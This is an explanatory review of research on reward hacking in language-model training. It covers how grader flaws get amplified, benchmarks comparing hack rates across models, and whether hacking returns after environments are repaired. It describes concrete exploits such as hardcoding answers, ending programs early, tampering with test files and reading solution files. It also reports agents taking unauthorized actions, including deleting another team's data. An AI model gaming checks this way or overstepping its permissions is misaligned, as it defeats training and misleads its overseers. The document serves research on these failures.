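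Xiaomi then had a hack agent attack the cleaned environments. The agent started from known exploits, searched for new ones, and found many that the cleanup had missed. Each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses, so Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run.

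The low rate is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to the repairs alone. Xiaomi had also trained the models on examples of corrected hacks, told them not to look up existing solutions, and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. It kept auditing attempts during training and used the findings to make further repairs. Only a matching run on the unrepaired environments could separate the effect of the repairs from the effects of these other measures. The 2% includes only the hacks that the monitoring could confirm, and in a batch of 25,000 attempts it could still mean up to 500 hacks per step.

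Xiaomi tested a change in grading by training the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash on coding tasks with and without a grading model. This grader examined all the attempts in a group, set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero and gave more reinforcement to the better solutions. Models trained without it increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors, relaxed validation or changed settings specifically for the evaluation, while those trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. Xiaomi gives no rates for these behaviors, and because the grader both penalized hacks and favored better solutions, it is unclear which mattered more. The comparison is still a rare case in which changing what the grader rewarded changed the model's behavior as well as its scores.

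The system cards that Anthropic publishes with its new models report lower hack rates for some of them. According to *Claude 4*, a third-party summary of the May 2025 card, Claude Opus 4 hardcoded answers 67% less on average than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The summary also says a prompt against hacking cut the rate on impossible tasks from 47% to 5%. The figures for impossible tasks may be out of date because Anthropic (2025) later corrected those results. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview also hacked less than Claude Opus 4.6 on the impossible coding problems covered in *Reward Hacking*.

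These tests differ, so the figures don't form a single trend. A drop from one model to the next also can't show how much repaired environments contributed, because new models differ in their pretraining and in their alignment training, which teaches them how to behave.

In 2026, after its agents had taken unauthorized actions, Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Meanwhile, it built a classifier to monitor those environments and tried to design it so that training would not reward models for evading it. Most training then resumed, but some environments remained paused until people could review them. Anthropic also renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misaligned behavior, and expanded its alignment training.

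If hacking falls after all this, the repairs will be only one possible cause. In separate experiments with Claude models, Anthropic found that three kinds of training each reduced misbehavior in test situations unlike those in the training data: documents about its principles for Claude, examples of good answers to difficult questions, and a diverse set of reinforcement learning environments. The first two can change a model's behavior even if no grader is repaired.

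## Which grader errors training amplifies

Training on MBPP's leaky tests barely changed the share of false reward. But agents that could access a project's later commits went from doing so occasionally to doing so in nearly every attempt during training. Other studies also disagree about whether training amplifies a base model's errors or only passes them on. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate.

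### Random errors and repeatable ones

A grader's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. They are systematic if it also depends on another feature of the task or the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to write a keyword that triggers a systematic error, but random errors have no such trigger for it to learn.

Suppose a grader reverses its verdict at random on 20% of answers. Correct answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so training still favors correct answers, but less strongly. At 50% the difference disappears, and training no longer favors correct answers.

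Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with random errors added to the test results. They reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts with a set probability, and made a new random draw each time a problem came up again. With up to 20% noise, the model's score on unseen problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with accurate tests. It was about 2 points lower at 30% noise and fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are rough, and the true loss at 20% noise could be as large as 2.9 points. Noise applied to individual attempts instead of whole groups did more damage, lowering the score by about 4 points at a rate of only 10%.

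Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time in these experiments, so, as they acknowledge, the experiments don't represent a grader with a permanent blind spot. When they replaced the tests with a small language model judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a larger judge, the score peaked at 0.871. They ran each judge only once, but the small judge's run looks much more like reward hacking than slow learning.

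In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a deliberately flawed grader. The models did sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the grader accepted any response that had the correct answer or contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, but their accuracy stopped improving too early because once every attempt earns a reward, there is nothing left to learn from. When the word was "python", the models wrote Python-like code and made up its output, and accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly", 0.6% for "python" and 85.6% for a sound grader.

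Both words fooled the grader equally well, but they came with different behavior. Egashira and colleagues found that whether training amplified a phrase depended mainly on how often the model used it before training and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Rare phrases that came with worse answers tended to fade, because correct answers earned reward more reliably.

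A grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it would harm training. When Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted near misses on either side of the correct sum, accuracy stalled. They then halved the accepted range by allowing near misses on only one side. The new grader made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. Rejecting correct answers did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese.

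### One wrong answer on 64 prompts

The keywords worked on every prompt. To study errors that work on only some prompts, Li and colleagues built an environment small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. A tiny transformer multiplies two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and answers with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the grader accepts the correct product and one designated wrong string, so its false-positive rate is always 1 in 99.

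Only the overlap between prompts changes. At one extreme every prompt has its own wrong string, and at the other all 64 accept the same one, say "97". Li and colleagues put some of these wrong answers into the model's supervised training, so that it already gave them before reinforcement learning. These are the averages over ten runs:

| Stage | Wrong share of accepted answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
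| Before reinforcement learning | 0.128 | 44.1% |
| After, if one prompt accepts each wrong answer | 0.025 | 97.4% |
| After, if all 64 accept the same wrong answer | 0.160 | 84.0% |

The wrong share moves from 0.128 because the prompts share the model's weights. If training were a pure filter, it would stay there in both cases. When "97" earns a reward on 3 × 4, the update also makes "97" more likely on 7 × 8. If the grader rejects "97" on 7 × 8, attempts there make it less likely on both. Updates from the 63 other prompts therefore make a wrong answer less likely if the grader accepts it on only one prompt, but not if the grader accepts it on all of them.

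Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each prompt its own copy of the network, which almost eliminated the effect of overlap. Even when the grader accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 prompts, the copies reached 95.9% accuracy and the wrong share fell by 9 percentage points.

### When a wrong answer gains ground

If the pass rate V, the share of answers that the grader accepts, is the same on every prompt, then an accepted answer scores 1 − V above the average and a rejected one scores V below it.

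Now take one wrong answer and let a be its weighted acceptance, the share of its influence that comes from prompts where the grader accepts it. A prompt has more weight if the model often gives the wrong answer there and if updates on that prompt carry over strongly to others. The accepting prompts push the answer up in proportion to a(1 − V), and the rejecting prompts push it down in proportion to (1 − a)V. The net push is

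a(1 − V) − (1 − a)V = a − V

To leading order, a wrong answer becomes more likely relative to the correct one while its weighted acceptance is above the current pass rate. The grader's overall false-positive rate doesn't appear in this rule. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied both overlap and the false-positive rate by a factor of eight. Overlap explained 43% of the variation in how far the odds of a wrong answer shifted, and the false-positive rate explained 12%.

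Because the pass rate V rises as the model learns, the same error can grow early in training and shrink later. In one case, the grader accepts the same wrong answer on 16 of the 64 prompts. The supervised examples had concentrated that answer on those 16 prompts, which held 68% of the total probability that the model gave it. If we weight only by these probabilities, a is 0.68. The grader initially accepts 47.5% of attempts, so the push is 0.68 − 0.475, or about +0.2, and the wrong answer becomes more likely. When the pass rate reaches 68%, the push is zero. At 90%, the push is −0.22, and the wrong answer becomes less likely.

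This simplified calculation treats a as constant, although it changes during training, and ignores how strongly each prompt affects the others. With those effects included, a starts at 0.94, so the wrong share would start to fall much later. In one version of the experiment, the wrong share for 16 prompts ended about 8 percentage points below its starting value, which fits the late decline but doesn't confirm the early rise.

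Whether training amplifies a grader error depends as much on where the model makes the mistake as on where the grader accepts it. Li and colleagues also trained base models that gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on all 64 prompts. Accepting the answer on half of the prompts was then not enough to sustain it, because the pass rate soon rose above one half. At the standard step size, training suppressed the answer unless the grader accepted it on all 64 prompts.

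### How firm the result is

The average of 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification by itself. The ten runs behind it ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median was 0.11, below the starting share. Without the worst run, the average would also be about 0.11.

The size of the training steps matters too. With steps three times as large, the wrong answer that every prompt accepted became more common in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. GRPO with sampled answers gave a similar rise of 66 points. With even larger steps, wrong answers that only one prompt accepted also became more common in every run. Li and colleagues therefore can't say in general whether an error will end above or below its starting level. Their firmer result is that, in every setup where training converged, wrong answers did better when more prompts accepted them.

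The rule also predicts direction only roughly. When results were averaged over prompts, it correctly predicted in 93% of cases whether the other prompts would make a wrong answer more or less likely, but for individual prompts it was right only 70% of the time. Effects it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes.

Li and colleagues suggest that overlap explains why earlier studies disagree. The mistakes that MBPP's tests accept are specific to each task, whereas the hack in *Countdown-Code*, editing the file that checks the answer, works on every task. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured weighted acceptance in either setting. If the rule holds, task-specific mistakes should also decline, but Zhang found that their share stayed roughly flat. Those runs may have been too short to show a decline, or a language model may share too little between unrelated programming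 mistakes for the effect to matter.

### A shortcut that works on every task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest larger test. In its tasks, a model reads descriptions of several eastbound and westbound trains and has to find the rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." The grader checks only whether the proposed rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of reasoning out a rule.

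Listing names works on every task of this kind, so its weighted acceptance is 1 and rejections never make it less likely. A second grader fixes this by renaming the trains and cars before it checks the rule, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, changing only the grader. With the original grader, the model's score and its score under the renaming test rose together until about step 250, then separated. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming grader, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The experiment had only one run per grader and one kind of puzzle, but the contrast is large, and one would expect the gap to appear late if the model had to find the shortcut first.

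Shortcuts also became much more common as tasks got harder. In tests of finished models, Helff and colleagues counted about 40 shortcuts across the ten easier levels and about 460 across the ten harder ones. This agrees with the threshold rule, since honest answers compete less with shortcuts where the pass rate is low. The support is only indirect because these tests involved no training, and a model that can't find the task's rule also has an obvious reason to list names.

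### Graders that overrate answers

Errors can also differ in direction. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a security policy allows or blocks an AI agent's action. A good explanation cites the features of the request that determine the decision and no others. A program can identify those features exactly, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation while the model trained on a flawed grader.

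The model's true score was 0.731 before this training. The table shows one run for each of five graders:

| What the grader got wrong | Grader's score late in training | True score on new policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Ignored irrelevant features in the explanation | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Checked only the decision, not the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Misread each feature 15% of the time | 0.515 | 0.678 |
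| Lacked one of the policy's rules | 0.619 | 0.875 |

The second grader rewarded any list of features sufficient to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where only three mattered. Padding works on any decision, much as "97" works on any multiplication. The third grader accepted almost everything, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

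Random noise in the grader lowered the true score almost as much as ignoring padding did. With ten features, misreading each one 15% of the time affects about 80% of explanations. But the noisy grader gave low scores, which would have alerted a developer, while the grader that ignored padding gave near-perfect ones. The grader with the missing rule gave scores that were far too low, but it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and this kind of training mostly uses the ranking.

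Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored too high or too low on average. These two measures, along with a short trial to see how often the rewards were all the same, predicted which kind of failure would follow but not how large it would be. Padding lowered the model's true score by about 0.22 in the original experiment, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten repetitions with other software, models and settings. The score fell in all ten, though in three the drop was small enough to be chance.

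### Weak and strong graders with the same rubric

Many tasks in medicine and science have no single answer to check, so developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and a language model decides which criteria a response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria the model had newly earned credit for and counted a credit as wrong if three frontier models all rejected it.

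| Domain | Wrong share with the weak grader | Wrong share with the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On responses written before training, the weak grader's false-positive rate was about twice the strong grader's in medicine and nearly four times as high in science. Across the training runs, the weak grader gave about seven times as many false positives as the strong one. The first comparison understated the difference because it used a fixed set of responses, whereas during training the model kept moving toward responses that the weak grader overrated.

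This experiment also shows that the pattern of errors can't explain everything, because their quantity matters even when their type stays the same. Both graders failed in nearly the same ways and proportions: they gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for claims that the response only implied, or for text that was merely on topic. The strong grader did so much less often. Its errors may have been too rare for vague answers to beat good ones, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the threshold rule.

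A better grader also can't correct a bad rubric. Even after training with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original one. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise. If most rubrics reward completeness and few penalize false claims, adding claims raises the score on almost every prompt.

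### Which flaws to repair first

Counting flaws does not distinguish an error that works on only one task from one instance of an error that works on all of them. Li and colleagues made a grader accept one shared wrong answer on all 64 prompts, as well as a separate wrong answer for each prompt. Removing the shared answer and removing the 64 separate ones each eliminated 64 false positives, but the first repair led to 98.7% accuracy and the second to 90.9%. With larger training steps, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The grader's own score was at least 0.973 under both repairs, so the reward would not have shown which repair was better.

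Shared weights explain only part of the gap. A model with separate parameters for each prompt still had a 6-point gap, probably because the base model gave the two kinds of wrong answer at different rates. Those 6 points account for most of the shared-weight model's gap at the smaller step size, but little of it at the larger one.

Ranking flaws by how many false rewards they produce can also put the wrong one first. Suppose a coding model has a pass rate of 50%. It mishandles an edge case in 10% of its attempts, and the tests miss 20% of those errors. It also ends the program early in 1% of attempts, and the grader accepts 90% of those. The edge-case error therefore earns false reward in 2% of attempts and the early exit in only 0.9%. But if updates carry over equally between tasks, the net push on each behavior is the rate at which it is accepted minus the overall pass rate. That is 0.2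 − 0.5 = −0.3 for the edge-case error and 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for the early exit, so training should make the edge-case error rarer and the early exit more common.

An auditor should therefore start with exploits that work regardless of the task, such as early exits, replaced test functions and phrases that fool a judge, especially if the base model already uses them. Those that work on hard tasks are the most urgent, because GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. The auditor should then look at mistakes that the model repeats across many tasks and that the tests usually miss. One-off errors can wait, unless the task is impossible to solve honestly.

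Finding flaws shared across tasks requires sorting wrong answers by how they pass the grader, not by task. Samples from the base model show which of these answers it already produces. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing as a complementary check, which means running the grader on many unusual or malformed answers before training. Fuzzing can find defects such as accepting printed output as proof that a program works, and it can expose exploits too rare to appear in a few thousand samples.

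The auditor also has to keep checking during training, since both the pass rate and the model's mistakes change. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a grader that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. After ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to push the model away from wrong ones, 95.2% of answers on new prompts were correct.

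## Why models differ in the same environment

Models hack at very different rates in the same environment, so the flaws that allow hacking don't alone determine how often it happens. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published tests of 20 models working as agents on the same 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists each model's hack rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rates as 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

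Chance can't explain a gap that wide, but it may explain smaller ones. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts more than attempts to fool a grader as cheating. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary, though it may only have been careless.

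Cheating rates differ within companies as well as between them. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Whatever causes these differences can change from one release to the next.

### Games with planted openings

An average over many scenarios can hide differences between kinds of hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* makes these differences visible by planting four ways to cheat in text-based games that come with a simulated file system. Software monitors every command and records whether the model has used one of them. In single-player games, the model can read a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's source code, such as one that lets a larger disk go on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi. In two-player games, it can read a file with its opponent's instructions or write to a file whose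 contents the opponent sees every turn.

Twelve models played 21 games, in five series of three games each. A series counts as hacked if the model used an opening at least once. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Wrote to the opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
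| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

How the models rank depends heavily on which flaw they can exploit. Across all 12 models, the correlation between reading the solution and exploiting the bug is practically zero. This is partly because the models hardly differed on bugs. Ten of the 12 exploited them in 28 to 44% of series, a range that chance could largely explain with about 25 series per model. The rates for reading the solution ranged from 0% to 56.3%, which is much too wide for chance to explain. This difference between the two flaws makes it doubtful that each model has a single tendency to hack.

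Hacks can be detected reliably in these games, but it is harder to establish whether a model intended them. The prompt didn't forbid reading other files, so a model might open the solution out of curiosity, and a weak model might trigger a bug without noticing. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* argues that most hacks were deliberate, because models that hacked once almost always hacked again, and some acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method to command-line and coding tasks.

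### Coding problems with editable tests

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on 154 hard programming problems. The agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a test script and the test cases, all of which it could edit. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent. Software detected edits to the test files, language models judged the final programs, and a person reviewed the flagged cases.

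On the 145 problems with sound tests, the three agents hardly differed in outright hacking. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 hardcoded answers to one problem, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 hardcoded answers to three, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro tampered with the tests on one. But Claude Code wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the problems, compared with 0.7% for Codex and none for Gemini CLI. One such program computed the answers for small inputs but printed 0 for all large ones, with a comment that most large test cases probably had that answer.

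Gabor and colleagues classify these programs as misaligned but not as reward hacking. Counting them as hacks would raise Claude Code's hack rate from 2.1% to about 23%. But about four in five of the programs failed the visible tests, so they would have earned no reward in training. How much the agents differ therefore depends on whether one counts attempts, successes or only blatant cheating.

The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers. One problem allowed any pair of numbers with a certain property, but its test accepted only (20250126, 1). Codex hardcoded answers to four of the nine, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three hacked far more often on these than on the sound problems. The environment affected outright hacking more here than the choice of agent did. Each agent also ran in its own developer's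 software, which could have affected its behavior.

### Two models with the same pretraining

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because they share their architecture, 671 billion parameters and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning, and trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Thaman tested both on the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which leaves ordinary shortcuts open in tasks that a model can also solve honestly, and recorded hacks in 0.6% of V3's runs and 13.9% of R1-Zero's. V3's confidence interval, 0.1 to 2.6%, lies far below R1-Zero's, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

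Thaman also reports a gap of about 12 to 15 percentage points in each of the four task families, but these figures deserve less weight. V3's overall interval corresponds to two hacks in about 275 scored items. Two hacks can fall in at most two families, yet the paper gives V3 a rate above zero in all four, so the family rates can't be simple shares of those items.

Pretraining data alone can't explain the overall gap, because both models had the same data. A difference in general ability probably can't either, since V3 completed 77.8% of the tasks and R1-Zero 81.2%. V3 was also capable of hacking, and its rate rose to 3.9% on the harder versions of the tasks. When it hacked, V3 mainly read files that contained answers, while R1-Zero more often skipped or faked required steps and tampered with the checks.

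So post-training must have caused the difference, but the comparison doesn't show which part of post-training did, because the base model's hack rate is missing. If the base model would hack in 1% of runs, reinforcement learning made R1-Zero more likely to hack. If it would hack in 14%, reinforcement learning changed little, and V3's fine-tuning suppressed an existing tendency. Measuring that rate would be difficult, because a base model needs examples or careful prompting before it will act as an agent.

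Even if reinforcement learning raised the rate, flawed graders may not have been the cause. Training with sound graders could also teach a model that only the final answer counts, and the model might then skip steps whenever it thinks nobody checks them. Thaman therefore treats the result as evidence about post-training as a whole, not reinforcement learning alone.

Other companies' models show a similar pattern, though these comparisons are less controlled. GPT-4o hacked in 0.9% of runs and the reasoning model o3 in 11.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hacked in 0.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.6%. Thaman also compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.9%, and describes 3.7 as the more reasoning-focused of the two. But Sonnet 4.5 is newer and probably had at least as much reinforcement learning. If so, the amount of reinforcement learning alone doesn't determine the rate, and Anthropic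 must have changed something else, perhaps the environments or the safety training.

### What could explain the differences

Models may behave differently in the same environment because they differ in their pretraining data, their safety training, their skill at finding exploits, their awareness of being tested, and the flaws in their past training environments. All five explanations can be true at once.

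The environments a model trained in earlier can produce gaps this large, as they did between the copies of Qwen3-4B trained with and without a replaceable test function. But outsiders can't inspect how Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash was trained, so the Qwen3-4B result doesn't show that flawed environments caused those models' scores.

Pretraining data can't explain why the DeepSeek models differ from each other, but it might help explain differences between models from different companies. The models in *Countdown-Code* behaved differently in the same environment, but they also differed in post-training, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Training on documents about hacks may not matter much by itself, since the documents that Golechha and colleagues used almost never led to hacking on coding problems unless the prompt encouraged it.

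Safety training could explain why hacking rates change so much between releases from one company. This training has to do more than teach the rules, because models often know them already. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. On Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their hacks, often on the grounds that the shortcut was more efficient. Models may therefore differ more in which excuses their training lets them accept than in whether they understand a task.

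Models also respond differently to the same instruction. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with and without orders not to cheat. The strictest order cut the average rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when the prompt forbade it. Each model ran each task only once per prompt, so some of those four increases may be due to chance.

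Skill can both increase and reduce hacking. A more skilled model finds more ways to cheat, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found less hacking when the solution file was harder to reach. In an extreme case described by MIRI, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. But a more skilled model also has less need to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and has the lowest hack rate in Gray Swan's tests. In the text games, Grok 4.1 Fast's average hack rate was more than three times GPT-5.4's, although the two models won about the same share of the games in which they didn't hack (51% and 52%). Ordering each model to cheat on the same tasks would help to measure its skill at cheating separately from its inclination to cheat.

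A low rate of reward hacking could be misleading if the model is aware of being tested. It might behave well because it suspects someone is watching, or it might cheat because it thinks only the score matters in a test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

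### How each side reads the evidence

Supporters of the incentive view think a model's tendency to hack reflects what its training rewarded. On this view, a model that fakes intermediate steps was probably rewarded by graders that didn't check them, and a model that rarely hacks had better graders or was penalized for hacking. The DeepSeek comparison fits this view, because the model that hacks much more is the one trained mainly on reward. Hamin and Edelman likewise say that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from converging on unintended solutions. The view's weakness is that it can explain any hack rate by assuming a history of rewards that nobody outside the company has seen.

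Supporters of the prior view emphasize the behaviors a model already produces before reinforcement learning, because these are available to be rewarded. Models that start with different probabilities of hacking can respond differently to the same incentives, as in *Countdown-Code*, and the uneven profiles in the text games might reflect differences in what each model habitually tries. The DeepSeek comparison is harder for supporters to explain, since R1-Zero and V3 began post-training with the same prior. They can reply that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning amplified hacks the base model already produced, while V3's fine-tuning made the same hacks rarer. This is possible but untested without samples from the base model.

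### What developers would have to disclose

To test these explanations, outsiders would need to know when each model acquired its tendency to hack. A developer could publish hack rates on one fixed set of hackable tasks for the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and before and after each round of reinforcement learning and safety training. The rates should include attempts as well as successes and be broken down by type of hack.

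The developer would also have to report, for each round, the share of tasks that were hackable, the attacker used to test them, and the share of rewarded attempts that were hacks, again by type. If a particular hack became common only in rounds whose graders accepted it, that would favor the incentive view. Evidence that two companies' base models already differed in the same ways as their finished models, even though their graders had accepted similar hacks, would support the prior view.

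Outsiders also need to know whether training included examples of corrected hacks or tasks resembling the published tests, and how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI partly addressed this by revising its system card to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training.

Luo and colleagues found frequent violations by GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro but none by GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a real improvement of this size would be surprising, because the two models came out less than two months apart and so plausibly had similar training. That inference is weak, because release dates reveal little about how a company trained its models. Hack rates from Astra's successive training stages would show whether it ever hacked and, if so, when it stopped.

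## Whether the tendency to hack outlasts the repair of the environment

Developers often find a flaw in an environment only after training has rewarded a model for exploiting it. Repairing the environment does not undo the changes that those rewards made to the model's weights. If further training in the repaired environment removes the tendency to hack, a late repair is nearly as good as an early one. Otherwise, the model may hack again when it encounters another flaw.

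### Relapse after training on sound tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) repaired a grader partway through training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competitive programming problems with incomplete tests. The model could cheat by returning an object that counts as equal to everything, ending the program early, or tampering with the test runner's configuration file. An attempt counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests but under 10% on a complete set. Hacks reached 25% of attempts at about step 164 and 40% by step 180. The researchers then copied the model several times and continued training each copy with a different grader.

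The hack rate of the copy that trained on the complete tests fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%. After 80 steps, the researchers switched back to the flawed grader without telling the model. The hack rate climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

The relapse was fast partly because some hacking remained. Suppose the original model hacked in one of every 10,000 attempts, and each training step multiplied the odds of a hack by the same factor. Climbing from 3% to 25% would then take about 30% as long as the first climb, or 48 steps instead of 164. The actual relapse was even faster, but the starting rate of one in 10,000 is a guess. A better comparison would be a copy of the model that trained on the complete tests for all 260 steps before training with the flawed grader.

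The model also kept its understanding of the exploits. Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the grader would accept it, and how. According to two judge models, the model answered all three questions well for 74% of the programs at the time the graders changed, and for 71% after training on the complete tests. The honest baseline was about 15%. Zhang cites this as an example of the most dangerous kind of hacking, because it does not show up in pass rates.

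But a model that can explain an exploit is not necessarily inclined to use it, since a good code reviewer can explain exploits too. Some evidence suggests that the understanding contributes to hacking. When the researchers removed the patterns of internal activity associated with that understanding, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding test barely changed. The intervention also made ordinary failures more common, so it affected more than the hacks.

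Partial repairs were much less effective than the complete tests. In three other copies, the researchers closed two of the openings and left the third open. After 60 more steps, the models used the remaining exploit in 49 to 61% of attempts, a higher share than all three exploits combined at step 180. Lyu and colleagues' models had likewise switched to another pattern when a new rule blocked the one they used.

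### Whose preferences the model follows

A model that hacks may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. Reward-seeking makes it harder to judge whether a repair has worked, because a reward-seeking model behaves as well under a sound grader as an honest model does. The two behave differently only when the reward-seeking model predicts that the grader will reward something other than what its users or developers want.

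Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, created that conflict deliberately. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wrote thousands of synthetic documents about a fictional world, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one version of this world, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other version, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on each version and gave both copies the same programming tasks. They then calculated

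R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with users.

The documents described more than one party's preference because, in early trials that described only one, models inferred that everyone else shared it. The researchers used fine-tuning because a model that reads an odd claim in its prompt may disbelieve it or suspect a test. They also kept the documents from showing how AI models behave, since a model might just copy what it reads. That precaution seems wise, because Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack could raise or lower its hacking, even though they didn't demonstrate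 any.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of GPT-OSS-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. The model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

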